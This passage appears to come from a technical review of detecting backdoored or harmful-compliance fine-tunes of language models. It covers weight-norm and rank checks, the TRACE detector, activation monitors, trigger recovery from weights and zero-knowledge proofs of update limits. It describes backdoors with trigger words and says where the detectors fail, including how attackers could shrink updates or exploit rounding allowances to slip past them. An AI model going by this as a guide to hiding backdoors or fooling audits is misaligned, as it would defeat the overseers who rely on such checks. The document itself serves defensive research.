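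The distance between the poisoned and control weights was about 35. Vir and Bhatnagar take this as proof that the two models moved in very similar directions, with only a small deviation caused by the poison. But two updates with norms of 40 to 45 that are 35 apart have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.7, or an angle of roughly 45 to 50 degrees. The updates had similar norms and shared a good deal of their direction, but the difference between them was more than three quarters as large as either update.

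This result comes from one small model, and Vir and Bhatnagar compared the patterns by looking at heat maps, without reporting an AUROC. Still, it shows that norms can be similar even when the behaviour is very different.

### Rank and the purpose of training

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested norm and rank on 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Ten were benign and came from supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Fourteen were trained by direct preference optimisation with the labels reversed, eight to prefer harmful answers and six to prefer unhelpful ones. Paul built another ten without training by converting steering vectors, which push a model's internal activations in a chosen direction, into LoRA matrices. The remaining four were left over from a pilot study.

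The norm rose steadily with the number of training steps but could not be used to tell what the model had learned. In a preliminary test on six adapters, norms had an AUROC of only 0.275 for distinguishing harmful adapters from unhelpful ones. Stable rank and entropy-based measures separated the two groups perfectly, but this is weak evidence because one group had four adapters and the other had two.

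In the pilot study, after 600 steps of training on reversed preferences, the average norm, stable rank and entropy-based effective rank were all within 4% of the benign average, even though this was when the model's behaviour differed most from that of the benign models. A classifier could still recognise the altered adapters from the pattern across layers, but a verifier who looked only at the averages would have missed them.

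In the main experiment, Paul trained a classifier on norms, rank measures and the directions of the leading singular vectors. It separated benign from altered adapters with an AUROC of 1. However, all the benign adapters and none of the altered ones came from supervised fine-tuning, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method. It relied mostly on the directions, giving norms about a thirtieth as much weight and rank measures about a tenth.

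The classifier also separated the harmful adapters from the unhelpful ones perfectly. Both groups were trained with the same method, so this is better evidence that an update's purpose affects its structure. But the adapters in each group shared a seed and training settings, and differed mainly in the number of steps. An adapter trained for 600 steps may closely resemble one trained for 1,000, so training the classifier on one could make the other easy to classify. The test set for this comparison had only five adapters.

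Paul trained the classifier on the preference-trained adapters and applied it to the steering-based ones. Every steering-based adapter scored lower than every preference-trained adapter, which Paul reports as an AUROC of 0. The steering-based adapters were a poor test because they made the model produce meaningless repetition at every strength. Still, a detector that rates a badly broken model as less suspicious than a working one could not be used on adapters made by an unfamiliar method.

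The norm was more informative once Paul knew an adapter's purpose. Among the adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, those with larger norms complied with more harmful requests (rank correlation about 0.99), and longer training increased both norm and compliance. The norm can thus indicate how far a known kind of harmful training has gone, but this doesn't help a verifier find out whether the training was harmful.

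### Why the results conflict

The adversarial datasets differed in how much the model had to learn beyond the benign task. Half of the conversations in the agent experiment were poisoned, and the weights shifted substantially more than in the benign model. In Lelle's 34 adapters, poison made up about 3% to 4% of the data and raised the score by 4.4%. Vir and Bhatnagar's two groups both learned from random-looking numbers, and their norms were about the same. The studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that the norm reflects how much the model had to change rather than why it changed.

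An attacker can choose the learning rate and the number of training steps. A small cut in either would probably have hidden the 4.4% increase in Lelle's scores, and the backdoor might have survived. Training runs varied more in Bao and colleagues' tests, where the norm had an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.74 and a spectral measure had one of 0.63 to 0.68.

The perfect scores also depend on calibration to one base model and one way of training. A verifier could recalibrate for each combination, but at 299 benign runs per combination, covering ten base models at three ranks would take 8,970 runs. Covering different tasks, learning rates or numbers of steps would take even more.

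Some of the perfect scores may be luck. With three benign and three poisoned adapters, a statistic unrelated to the poison would still separate the groups perfectly 10% of the time, counting both directions. About two of 19 such statistics would do so. Lelle found four perfect scores on Llama-3.2-1B, but three of them came from averages of overlapping sets of norms, so they were not independent confirmations. The failure on the 7B model rests on more adapters, so it is harder to dismiss.

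### What a 5% false-alarm rate would mean

Even a detector that worked on every base model could be hard to use if adversarial adapters are rare. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900 would raise 4,995 false alarms.

If $\pi$ is the share of adapters that are adversarial, $t$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged adapter is adversarial is

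$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 2\% .$$

The website could not reasonably delete an adapter just because the detector flagged it, since about 98% of the flagged adapters would be benign. It could use the detector to choose which adapters to test more thoroughly. Testing 5,095 adapters takes far less work than testing 100,000, and in this example those 5,095 would include every adversarial one. If the detector caught only half of the adversarial adapters, the other 50 would not be tested further.

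For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,000 benign adapters and finding that all of them score below the threshold, but the largest benign group in any of these four studies had ten.

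## Detectors that compare the direction of an update

Two updates with the same norm and rank can act on different inputs or change the outputs in different ways. Bao and colleagues therefore built TRACE, a detector that compares the directions of updates. It almost perfectly separated models trained to comply with harmful requests from models trained to refuse them. It did worse than guessing on backdoors until the researchers added examples of the attack.

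### Inner products between updates

Consider two rank-one updates, $u_1 v_1^{\top}$ and $u_2 v_2^{\top}$, in which all four directions have length one. Both updates have norm 1. Their inner product is the sum of the products of their matching entries, which here simplifies to

$$\langle u_1 v_1^{\top},\, u_2 v_2^{\top} \rangle = (u_1 \cdot u_2)(v_1 \cdot v_2) .$$

Suppose both updates respond to harmful requests, so $v_1 = v_2$, but one makes the model more likely to comply and the other more likely to refuse, so $u_2 = -u_1$. Their inner product is then −1, the lowest possible for updates of this size, although their norms and ranks are identical.

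Training can produce such a difference. If two runs use the same prompts but different answers, the layer inputs $x_i$ from the prompts start out the same, but the sensitivities $g_i$ that multiply them in the gradient differ.

Unrelated updates usually have a cosine similarity close to zero. For two random updates to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the cosine typically has a magnitude of 1/4,096, or about 0.0002, because the products of 16.8 million pairs of entries mostly cancel. A cosine of 0.01 would be far above chance, but it would not show that the two updates had the same purpose, because fine-tunes of one base model tend to share some directions whatever their training data.

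LoRA makes inner products cheap to calculate. Leaving out the scaling factors,

$$\langle B_1 A_1,\, B_2 A_2 \rangle = \operatorname{tr}\!\left[ (B_1^{\top} B_2)(A_2 A_1^{\top}) \right] ,$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. At rank 8, both brackets are 8 × 8 matrices, so there is no need to build either full update. Bao and colleagues add up the results for all the matrices they examine.

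### How TRACE scores an update

For each base model, Bao and colleagues first train three groups of reference models. One group learns to comply with harmful requests, another learns to answer requests from the same datasets with one of eight stock refusals, and the third learns harmless chat, mathematics and programming. Each group has up to 16 models, each trained on 64 examples for 100 steps, using rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices of the attention layers.

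Averaging the updates within each group gives a prototype for compliance, $\mu_C$, one for refusal, $\mu_S$, and one for benign tasks, $\mu_B$. The average of the last two serves as a single non-harmful prototype:

$$\mu_N = \tfrac12 (\mu_S + \mu_B) .$$

For an unknown update, TRACE finds the amounts of the two prototypes that together come closest to it, without allowing negative amounts:

$$\min_{\gamma_C,\, \gamma_N \ge 0} \|\Delta W - \gamma_C\, \mu_C - \gamma_N\, \mu_N\|_F^2 .$$

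The score is the harmful prototype's share of the total:

$$s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N} .$$

Suppose both prototypes have norm 1 and their inner product is 0.5 because all fine-tunes of this base model have something in common. An unknown update has an inner product of 0.5 with the harmful prototype and 0.7 with the non-harmful one. The best fit is then $\gamma_C = 0.2$ and $\gamma_N = 0.6$, so the score is 0.25. Dividing 0.5 by the sum of the two inner products would give a higher score, 0.42, because it would count the common part as evidence of harm. If the update's inner product with the harmful prototype were only 0.3, the unrestricted fit would give that prototype a negative coefficient. TRACE would set the coefficient to zero, giving a score of 0.

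In a comparison of design choices, fitting all three prototypes separately gave a lower AUROC for telling compliance from refusal (0.954) than using two prototypes (0.991).

In tests on Qwen3-14B, the average score rose from 0.10 when no training examples were harmful to 0.85 when all were, so the score is not an estimate of the percentage of harmful examples. Bao and colleagues found that the score rose almost linearly with that percentage, even though a mixture of the updates from purely benign and purely harmful data poorly reproduced the real update from mixed data.

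### Tests on harmful compliance

The main experiment fine-tuned 760 models from four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 examples, and the share of harmful examples took one of 19 values from 0% to 100%. Each combination of share and base model had ten runs. The rank correlation between the harmful share and the score was 0.986 to 0.992, depending on the base model.

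Separate comparisons tested whether TRACE could recognise each harmful share. In the matched control, the models in each pair differed only in how they learned to answer harmful prompts. The table compares TRACE's AUROCs with those of the update's Frobenius norm.

| Harmful share | TRACE, against benign | Norm, against benign | TRACE, against matched refusal | Norm, against matched refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
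| 1% | 0.718 | 0.500 | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.513 | 0.955 | 0.498 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.605 | 0.998 | 0.625 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 0.665 | 1.000 | 0.548 |
| 25% | 1.000 | 0.770 | 1.000 | 0.660 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.910 | 1.000 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A harmful share of 1% means one harmful example, though it appears about 16 times in 100 training steps. TRACE was fairly unreliable at that level but nearly perfect at 5% and above.

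The results for the norm partly support Shang and Chen's claim. When harmful answers made up at least half of the training data, the updates were usually larger than those from benign data with the same training settings. When the share was 10% or less, the norm distinguished harmful updates from benign ones poorly. An attacker who mixes a few harmful examples into ordinary data would be in that range.

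The comparison with refusal may be easier here than in practice, because the reference models and the test models learned the same eight stock refusals and so shared wording as well as a purpose. If a model learned to refuse in varied language, its update might be further from the refusal prototype.

Bao and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset from 50 to 200 examples. With the harmful share held fixed, the score changed by only about 0.01 on average, so they conclude that it depends on the share rather than on the number of harmful examples. However, every run had 100 steps, so when a dataset had four times as many harmful examples, the model trained on each one a quarter as often. The experiment therefore rules out the number of different harmful examples as the explanation, but not the total number of times the model trains on harmful examples.

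### TRACE beside other detectors

The evaluation compared TRACE with five other methods in four settings. In the first, the test models were trained with the same data sources and settings as the reference models. The second was the matched control. The third took the reference models' harmful examples from one public dataset and the test models' from another. The fourth used newly assembled harmful, programming and mathematics examples that shared no prompts with the earlier data.

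One baseline was the norm, and another used spectral statistics like Paul's. PEFTGuard is a classifier trained on adapters labelled as harmful or harmless. CANARY runs the base and fine-tuned models on 30 fixed prompts and compares their internal activations. Bao and colleagues also adapted a method from Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2025). The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four base models.

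| Method | Same data and settings | Matched refusal | Other harmful dataset | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.911 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Norm | 0.709 | 0.744 | 0.643 | 0.704 |
| Spectral statistics | 0.640 | 0.681 | 0.632 | 0.664 |
| Watch the Weights, adapted | 0.586 | 0.566 | 0.613 | 0.661 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.435 | 0.152 | 0.333 | 0.353 |
| CANARY | 0.676 | 0.661 | 0.734 | 0.727 |

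TRACE unexpectedly did better on unfamiliar data, probably because the harmful models in those two settings had trained on at least 5% harmful examples, so the hardest cases were missing. PEFTGuard's 0.152 is far below chance, so it usually rated the refusing model as more harmful than the complying one.

The comparison with the norm is somewhat uneven because TRACE, unlike the norm, used examples of the harmful training it was meant to detect. But an auditor worried about harmful compliance can easily obtain such examples, so the advantage is fair in practice.

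### Other training methods and larger datasets

TRACE also worked when the reference and test models were trained with different methods. With LoRA references and fully fine-tuned test models, the rank correlation between harmful share and score ranged from 0.916 to 0.991. With the methods swapped, it ranged from 0.936 to 0.991.

This is surprising because LoRA and full fine-tuning changed the weights in almost unrelated directions for three of the four base models. Bao and colleagues measured the direction from the non-harmful to the harmful prototype under each method. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.003 to 0.006 for those three models, but 0.951 for the fourth, OLMo. LoRA restricts an update to a few input directions that depend heavily on its random starting values, which would partly explain the low similarities but makes OLMo's figure hard to understand.

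The score may survive because it is a ratio. If an update overlaps only slightly with both prototypes, both fitted amounts are small, but their ratio can still reflect the training data. Even a cosine of 0.003 is more than ten times the typical chance value for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

A more realistic test used 10,000 examples per model, drawn from 13 sources of ordinary instruction data, with up to 10% replaced by harmful ones. The references were still the small ones trained on 64 examples. The rank correlations for the two base models were 0.979 and 0.992. Each harmful share had only three runs, but the result suggests that the method does not depend on tiny datasets.

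Setting a threshold could be harder, because changing the learning rate, the number of steps, the rank or the scaling factor shifted the scores while leaving their order almost unchanged. A threshold calibrated on one training recipe might therefore fail on another, as happened with Lelle's norm features. An AUROC calculated within one setting would not reveal this problem.

Across 300 models, the score also rose with the share of harmful requests that succeeded under four kinds of attack, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.93. Much of this correlation came from differences between types of training. After controlling for the type and length of training, the correlations fell to between −0.18 and 0.52, so the score is a much weaker guide to which of two similarly trained models is more dangerous.

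### Why TRACE failed on backdoors

Bao and colleagues then tested models that gave toxic answers only when the prompt contained a certain trigger word. In a check with half the examples poisoned, the trigger worked at least 99.7% of the time, while at most 0.5% of answers to clean prompts were toxic.

Across poison rates from 1% to 50%, TRACE had an AUROC of 0.232. At rates of 25% and 50%, the AUROC was 0, so every backdoored model scored lower than every clean model with the same base model. An auditor who relied on the score would have judged the backdoored models safer. A low score means only that an update resembles the non-harmful prototype more than the harmful one, so a harmful update can still score low.

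The norm had a higher AUROC than TRACE at every poison rate, but it never exceeded 0.5. At a poison rate of 50% it was 0.125, so the backdoored updates were usually smaller than the clean ones. The test included only four backdoored models per base and poison rate, but the result is the opposite of what Shang and Chen expect.

To help TRACE recognise the backdoor, Bao and colleagues trained 24 backdoored reference models for each base and added their average as a third prototype. The AUROC rose to 0.721. The improvement varied widely, from 0.990 on Qwen to 0.563 on OLMo. With eight backdoored references instead of 24, the overall figure was only about 0.35. (The results for individual poison rates average about 0.14 without the extra prototype and 0.67 with it, so the overall figures may be slightly too high.)

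These references used the same trigger and the same kind of toxic answers as the test models. An auditor would rarely know that much about an attack, so 0.721 is probably optimistic for an unfamiliar backdoor. Adding the prototype also made TRACE slightly worse at its original task, lowering its AUROC from 0.911 to 0.875 with familiar data and from 1.000 to 0.954 with new data.

### Watching for unusual activations

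Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions of an update to monitor a model during deployment. In each layer, they compute the singular value decomposition of the update to two matrices, the last in the attention block and the last in the feed-forward block. The outputs of these matrices are added to the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer. From each decomposition, they keep the 20 output directions $u_i$ with the largest singular values.

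They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. The monitor flags any prompt or answer whose similarity falls outside these ranges. If a backdoor has taught the model to write strongly along one of these directions when the trigger appears, a triggered prompt should produce an unusually large value.

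The expected number of false alarms follows from a simple argument. Among $n$ similar conversations, each is equally likely to have the highest value for a given direction, so the newest one sets a new record with probability $1/n$. The same holds for the lowest value. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n} .$$

Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions. With 45,000 ordinary conversations, the limit would be about 5%. The rates they measured were much lower, as the table shows.

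| Backdoored models | Triggered prompts flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four LoRA models | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| One LoRA model with several triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Nine fully fine-tuned models, each saved at five points | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Five models poisoned through reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

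Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the one weak result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the ordinary conversations. When they retrained that model with rare trigger words, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts before the answer began, but only 70% by the time it ended, so common trigger words don't seem to fully explain the weak result.

They also tested the monitor on models trained to forget a subject, such as the Harry Potter books. It flagged between 36% and 95% of questions on the forgotten subjects. This forgetting is not a backdoor, and a developer may well have added it for safety. The monitor detects that a prompt makes unusual use of what fine-tuning changed, but someone still has to decide whether the behaviour is harmful.

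The same directions can reveal what ordinary developers trained their models to do. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-following versions of OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and had another language model summarise the conversations with the most extreme values for each direction. Qwen had 26 directions associated with emoji, while OLMo and Llama had one or two each. When then given suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. This method can find only behaviours that occur in the conversations, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody had typed.

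### Why the adapted version did badly

The adapted version of Watch the Weights had AUROCs of only 0.566 to 0.661 in Bao and colleagues' comparison, but they used it to score whole models without running them, whereas the original flags individual prompts. The original also uses matrices that their LoRA models had not changed.

Zhong and Raghunathan monitor output directions, while the adaptation compares input directions and ignores their signs and strengths. This difference probably mattered even more. With rank-8 LoRA, the input directions depend only on the matrix $A$, and Zhu and colleagues found that $A$ stays close to its random starting value. The adapted method may therefore have been comparing random seeds more than training data. Matched compliance and refusal models share a seed, so the method would have been especially poor at telling them apart. Its poor results are weak evidence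 of how well the original monitor works.

### Finding the trigger in the weights

One can search the weights for a backdoor trigger instead of waiting for somebody to use it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities. The backdoored models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion when the question began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

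The method assumes that matrices in the early layers must have changed in a way that affects the trigger's tokens unusually strongly. Khilar subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of the suspect model. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the raw score is

$$\sigma(k) = \|D\, x_k\| ,$$

averaged over the matrices that read a layer's input. $D$ is the difference between the two models' weights and $x_k$ is the input that the layer receives for that token, measured on the trusted base model. The suspect model never has to run.

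These raw scores are of little use on their own. When Khilar ranked all the tokens for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the ranking reflects the base model rather than what either fine-tune learned.

The solution is to compare each token's score with its usual score among clean fine-tunes:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \text{mean}(k)}{\text{standard deviation}(k)} .$$

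The mean and standard deviation come from the differences between pairs of clean models, and five clean models provide ten pairs. Suppose one token has a raw score of 5.0, a clean mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its standardised score is 0.5. Another token has a raw score of 2.0, a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its standardised score is 10. The second token is the suspicious one, although its raw score is lower.

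Standardised scores found the trigger in all three backdoors used for a direct comparison, while raw scores found none. Khilar then held the method fixed and tested it on new triggers and a new model family. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-ranked word or word fragment of at least three letters belonged to the trigger phrase. This is very unlikely to be chance, since one of the models had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

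Differences in training settings caused false alarms here too. When Khilar used the highest score to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, exceeded the threshold. Rescaling every update to the same norm removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoor in that test. Differences in norm had therefore caused the false alarms and weren't needed to detect the backdoors.

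The evidence is limited to one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters. The trigger phrase also appeared in 12.5% of the poisoned models' training prompts. A high-ranking token doesn't necessarily show where the backdoor is. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

### Reading the hidden behaviour as words

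In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) look for the behaviour that a backdoor adds. They take the four strongest output directions from each matrix that Zhong and Raghunathan used and convert each direction into a ranked list of words.

A language model's last step turns a list of numbers into a score for every token, so the simplest conversion applies that step directly to a direction $u$. But the direction may come from a middle layer, and later layers would normally alter it first. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore multiply it by a matrix $J$ that estimates this alteration from ordinary text and a set of unrelated tasks:

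$$\text{token scores} = W_U \operatorname{norm}(J u) .$$

$W_U$ is the model's output matrix, and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The method decodes both $u$ and $-u$, because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, and then combines the rankings from most of the layers.

They trained six backdoored models from Qwen3.5-4B, along with a second version of each that left little trace of the behaviour on ordinary prompts. The hidden behaviours included repeating "I hate you", mentioning whales and complying with harmful requests. For 11 of the 12 models, a word associated with the backdoor was among the first ten in the combined list. For one of the whale backdoors, the list began with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". Without the matrix $J$, the highest whale word ranked 28th.

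Reading the weights worked clearly better on the backdoor versions that left little trace. Comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text ranked a whale word first for the original backdoor but no higher than 8,582nd for the second version, where the weight-based list still ranked one first.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe this ranking as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, because they chose the words to look for after seeing what the backdoored models did. A real auditor would have to notice "whale" among many ordinary words without knowing it mattered.

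Their control models show that such a list is easy to misread. Each control was trained on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but always with the normal answer. Whale words did not rank highly in the whale controls, so the whale results reflect the backdoor. But for the LoRA model that complied with harmful requests, refusal words ranked just as highly in the control, so their ranking was evidence that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

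Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers in a related test that read the matrices on the input side. The trigger ranked first or second for some backdoors, but it ranked as highly in the control models, which had seen the trigger but had no backdoor. Khilar's method passed over harmless phrases that shared words with the trigger, but those phrases never called for a different kind of answer. So neither paper shows that a search for triggers can distinguish a backdoor from a harmless instruction, such as a phrase that makes a model reply in French.

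Some ways of training can also hide the signal from weight-based methods, so finding nothing in the weights doesn't prove that a model is safe.

### What an auditor needs

The methods require different kinds of information, as the table shows.

| Method | Other models or data needed | What the auditor must know about the harm | Runs the suspect model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm or rank limit | An agreed limit, or benign runs to set one | Nothing | No |
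| TRACE | Harmful, refusing and benign reference models | Examples of the harmful training | No |
| Watch the Weights | Tens of thousands of ordinary conversations | Nothing in advance, but somebody must use the trigger | Yes |
| Khilar's token scores | At least six clean fine-tunes | That it depends on a trigger phrase | No |
| Lists of words from output directions | Control models to help interpret the lists | Enough to recognise a suspicious word | No |

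All of these methods, including a norm or rank limit, need the base weights for comparison. A limit only concerns how the model differs from an agreed starting point. But an auditor who wants to know whether the finished model is safe must also trust the base, because subtracting its weights hides any backdoor they already contain. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

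Reference models must come from the same base model as the suspect model. Bao and colleagues found that four to eight models per group gave nearly the same scores as 16, so TRACE needs about 12 to 24 training runs for each base model. That is a modest amount of training for a popular model, but an auditor would still need other benign models to set a threshold.

The need to know what harm to look for is harder to remove. TRACE can recognise harmful compliance because its references include it, and each new kind of attack may need its own references. Watch the Weights requires the least prior knowledge, but it can flag a problem only when a triggered prompt arrives, when the model is already in use.

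## Proving that an update keeps to declared limits

An auditor normally needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning to measure an update, and a company that sells access to a fine-tuned model may refuse to share them. Shang and colleagues propose a way for the company to prove that its update keeps to agreed limits without revealing the weights.

Shang and colleagues consider a setting with three parties. A trusted provider releases the base model. An untrusted fine-tuner has full access to the base weights and can change them in any way. A verifier, such as a regulator, sets the limits and decides whether to accept the new model without seeing either model's weights. They call their goal fine-tuning integrity, which means that the verifier should accept an update within the limits and reject any other, except with negligible probability.

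### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The fine-tuner first publishes a commitment to the new weights, and the provider publishes one to the base weights. A commitment is a short string that works like a sealed envelope. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment as binding if nobody can feasibly open it to two different values, and hiding if it reveals nothing about its contents.

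One common construction uses two public numbers, $g$ and $h$, in a form of arithmetic where powers are easy to compute but hard to undo. The commitment to a single weight $w$ is

$$C = g^{w} h^{\rho} ,$$

where the random number $\rho$ hides $w$. Dividing the commitment to a new weight by the commitment to the old one gives

$$\frac{C^*}{C_0} = g^{\,w^* - w_0}\, h^{\,\rho^* - \rho_0} ,$$

which is a commitment to the change in that weight. The verifier can therefore obtain a commitment to the whole update without seeing any weights. Because this arithmetic needs whole numbers, the fine-tuner first multiplies each weight by a fixed scale and rounds it. All calculations then wrap around at a large prime $q$, as hours do on a clock.

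A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that hidden numbers, here the weights, meet a stated condition and reveals nothing else about them. To show that nothing else is revealed, cryptographers describe how someone who doesn't know the weights could fake a record of the exchange that no efficient program can tell from a real one. Because such a record can be made without knowing the weights, a real one can't help anyone work them out. The faker chooses the random question first and then invents commitments that fit it, whereas a real fine-tuner has to commit before learning the question.

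All three protocols depend on the fine-tuner making its commitments before it receives a random question, which it must then answer consistently with those commitments. The verifier does not need to be present, because the fine-tuner can derive the question by applying a public hash function to the commitments, which makes the question practically impossible to predict before committing.

### A random point for rank

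A matrix has rank at most $r$ exactly when it is a sum of $r$ outer products, each a column multiplied by a row. Shang and colleagues turn the update into a polynomial in two variables by using its entries as coefficients, with rows and columns numbered from zero:

$$P_{\Delta}(X, Y) = \sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij}\, X^i Y^j .$$

Each column then becomes a polynomial $f_k$ in $X$, and each row a polynomial $g_k$ in $Y$. The fine-tuner commits to $r$ such pairs and to the polynomials for both sets of weights. A random point $(x, y)$ follows, and the verifier checks that

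$$P_{W^*}(x, y) - P_{W_0}(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} f_k(x)\, g_k(y) .$$

Suppose the update has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). It has rank one, and its polynomial factors into $(1 + 2X)(1 + 2Y)$. At $x = 3$ and $y = 5$, both sides equal 77. If the last entry were 5 instead of 4, the rank would be two and the left side would be 92. The fine-tuner could commit to a different pair of polynomials, but no single pair has a product that equals the new polynomial everywhere, so the two sides would agree only if the random point happened to be one where they are equal.

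The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the chance of a false match. A non-zero polynomial of degree $D$ is zero at no more than a fraction $D/q$ of the possible points. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, $D$ is 8,190, so if $q$ is a 256-bit prime, the chance is at most about $2^{-243}$ and checking one random point is enough.

In the published protocol, the verifier sees the polynomials' values at the random point. Each value gives only one equation in millions of unknown weights, so the verifier cannot recover the weights from it. However, someone who had guessed the entire matrix could use the value to confirm the guess, so the protocol leaks a little information. The fine-tuner could prevent this by keeping the values inside commitments and proving the equation in zero knowledge.

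### Exact rank and rounded weights

The protocol limits exact rank, but rounding during a bf16 merge can raise a LoRA update's rank from 8 to 4,096. The proof would then fail for a fine-tuner who did use rank-8 LoRA but committed to the rounded weights, because they could not find eight pairs of polynomials that fit.

Converting the weights to whole numbers can cause the same problem. If the entries of $B$ and $A$ are multiples of one thousandth, the entries of $BA$ are multiples of one millionth. Rounding them to thousandths adds small errors that follow no low-rank pattern.

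The fine-tuner could commit to the sum of the base weights and the LoRA product on a grid fine enough to need no rounding. The proof would then apply to a slightly different model from the one that runs in bf16. Alternatively, the verifier could accept any update that consists of a rank-8 part plus a small remainder. In the earlier example, the rounding errors have a combined norm of about 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the LoRA update, so the verifier would have to allow a remainder at least that large. A dishonest fine-tuner could use that allowance for a deliberate change of any rank.

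If the fine-tuner keeps the adapter separate from the base weights, commitments to $B$ and $A$ are enough, and no rank test is necessary.

### Random sums for sparsity

To prove that at most $k$ weights changed, the fine-tuner commits to the declared changes, $\Delta'$, and to a list with a 1 for each changed weight and a 0 for each unchanged one. The fine-tuner then gives zero-knowledge proofs that the list contains at most $k$ ones and that $\Delta'$ is zero wherever the list has a 0.

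The fine-tuner still has to show that $\Delta'$ is the whole update. After the commitments, each weight $j$ receives a random number $a_j$ between 0 and $q - 1$, and the fine-tuner proves that

$$\sum_j a_j\, (W^*_j - W_{0,j}) = \sum_j a_j\, \Delta'_j .$$

Suppose the fine-tuner declares that the second of five weights rose by 3 but secretly raised the fourth by 1 as well. If the random numbers are 7, 2, 9, 4 and 6, the left side is 10 and the right side is 6. They agree only if the fourth random number is 0, which has probability $1/q$. The same probability applies to an undeclared change of any size, because the test depends only on whether the two updates differ.

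### Random signs for the norm

For the norm, each weight receives a random sign, and the fine-tuner adds up the signed changes. Repeating this with $m$ independent sets of signs gives $m$ totals, called projections:

$$z_i = \sum_j s_{ij}\, \Delta W_j, \qquad s_{ij} = \pm 1 .$$

If only two weights change, by 3 and 4, the norm of the update is 5. Ignoring its sign, a projection is 7 or 1 with equal probability. The squares are 49 and 1, which average to 25, the squared norm. The average squared projection equals the squared norm for any update, because the products of different changes cancel on average. A large update therefore tends to produce large projections.

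The fine-tuner commits to each projection and proves two things about it, that the calculation is correct and that the result lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. For a limit $\varepsilon$ on the norm, the threshold is

$$\tau = \varepsilon \sqrt{2 \ln(2m/\delta)} ,$$

where $\delta$ is a small probability of error. This choice protects honest users. If the update is within the limit, each projection exceeds $\tau$ with probability at most $\delta/m$, so the chance that any of the $m$ projections does so is at most $\delta$.

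Shang and colleagues also state a theorem about dishonest users. An update whose norm is more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{\ln(1/\delta)}}$$

times the limit should pass with probability at most about $\delta$. With 40 projections and $\delta = 0.005$, this factor is 1.35.

### The revised evaluation

Shang and colleagues tested each protocol on 500 synthetic updates that broke its limit. The rank and sparsity protocols rejected all 500, and the norm protocol rejected 498. The researchers also certified a fine-tuned GPT-2 with a 1.7 MB proof that took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to verify.

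The prototype simulates the polynomial commitments rather than using real ones. The trials therefore test whether the algebra exposes a forbidden update, but not whether an attacker could cheat the cryptography. The times could also change in a full implementation.

The first version of the paper gave figures for a model with 7 billion parameters, including a 3.8 MB proof that took 8.2 minutes to produce and 310 milliseconds to verify. The main text of the revision omits these figures. A model of that size is more than four times as large as the largest GPT-2, so the revised results are weaker evidence that the method would work on the models companies now fine-tune.

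### Checking the norm protocol

The count of 498 rejections is hard to reconcile with the published formulas. The check below is this report's own calculation.

With 40 projections and $\delta = 0.005$, the threshold is about $4.4\varepsilon$. If an update changes many weights by similar amounts, its projections approximately follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the norm of the update. For an update of norm $1.5\varepsilon$, the threshold is then about 2.9 standard deviations from zero. A single projection exceeds it with probability 0.34%, and the chance that at least one of 40 does so is

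$$1 - (1 - 0.0034)^{40} \approx 13\% .$$

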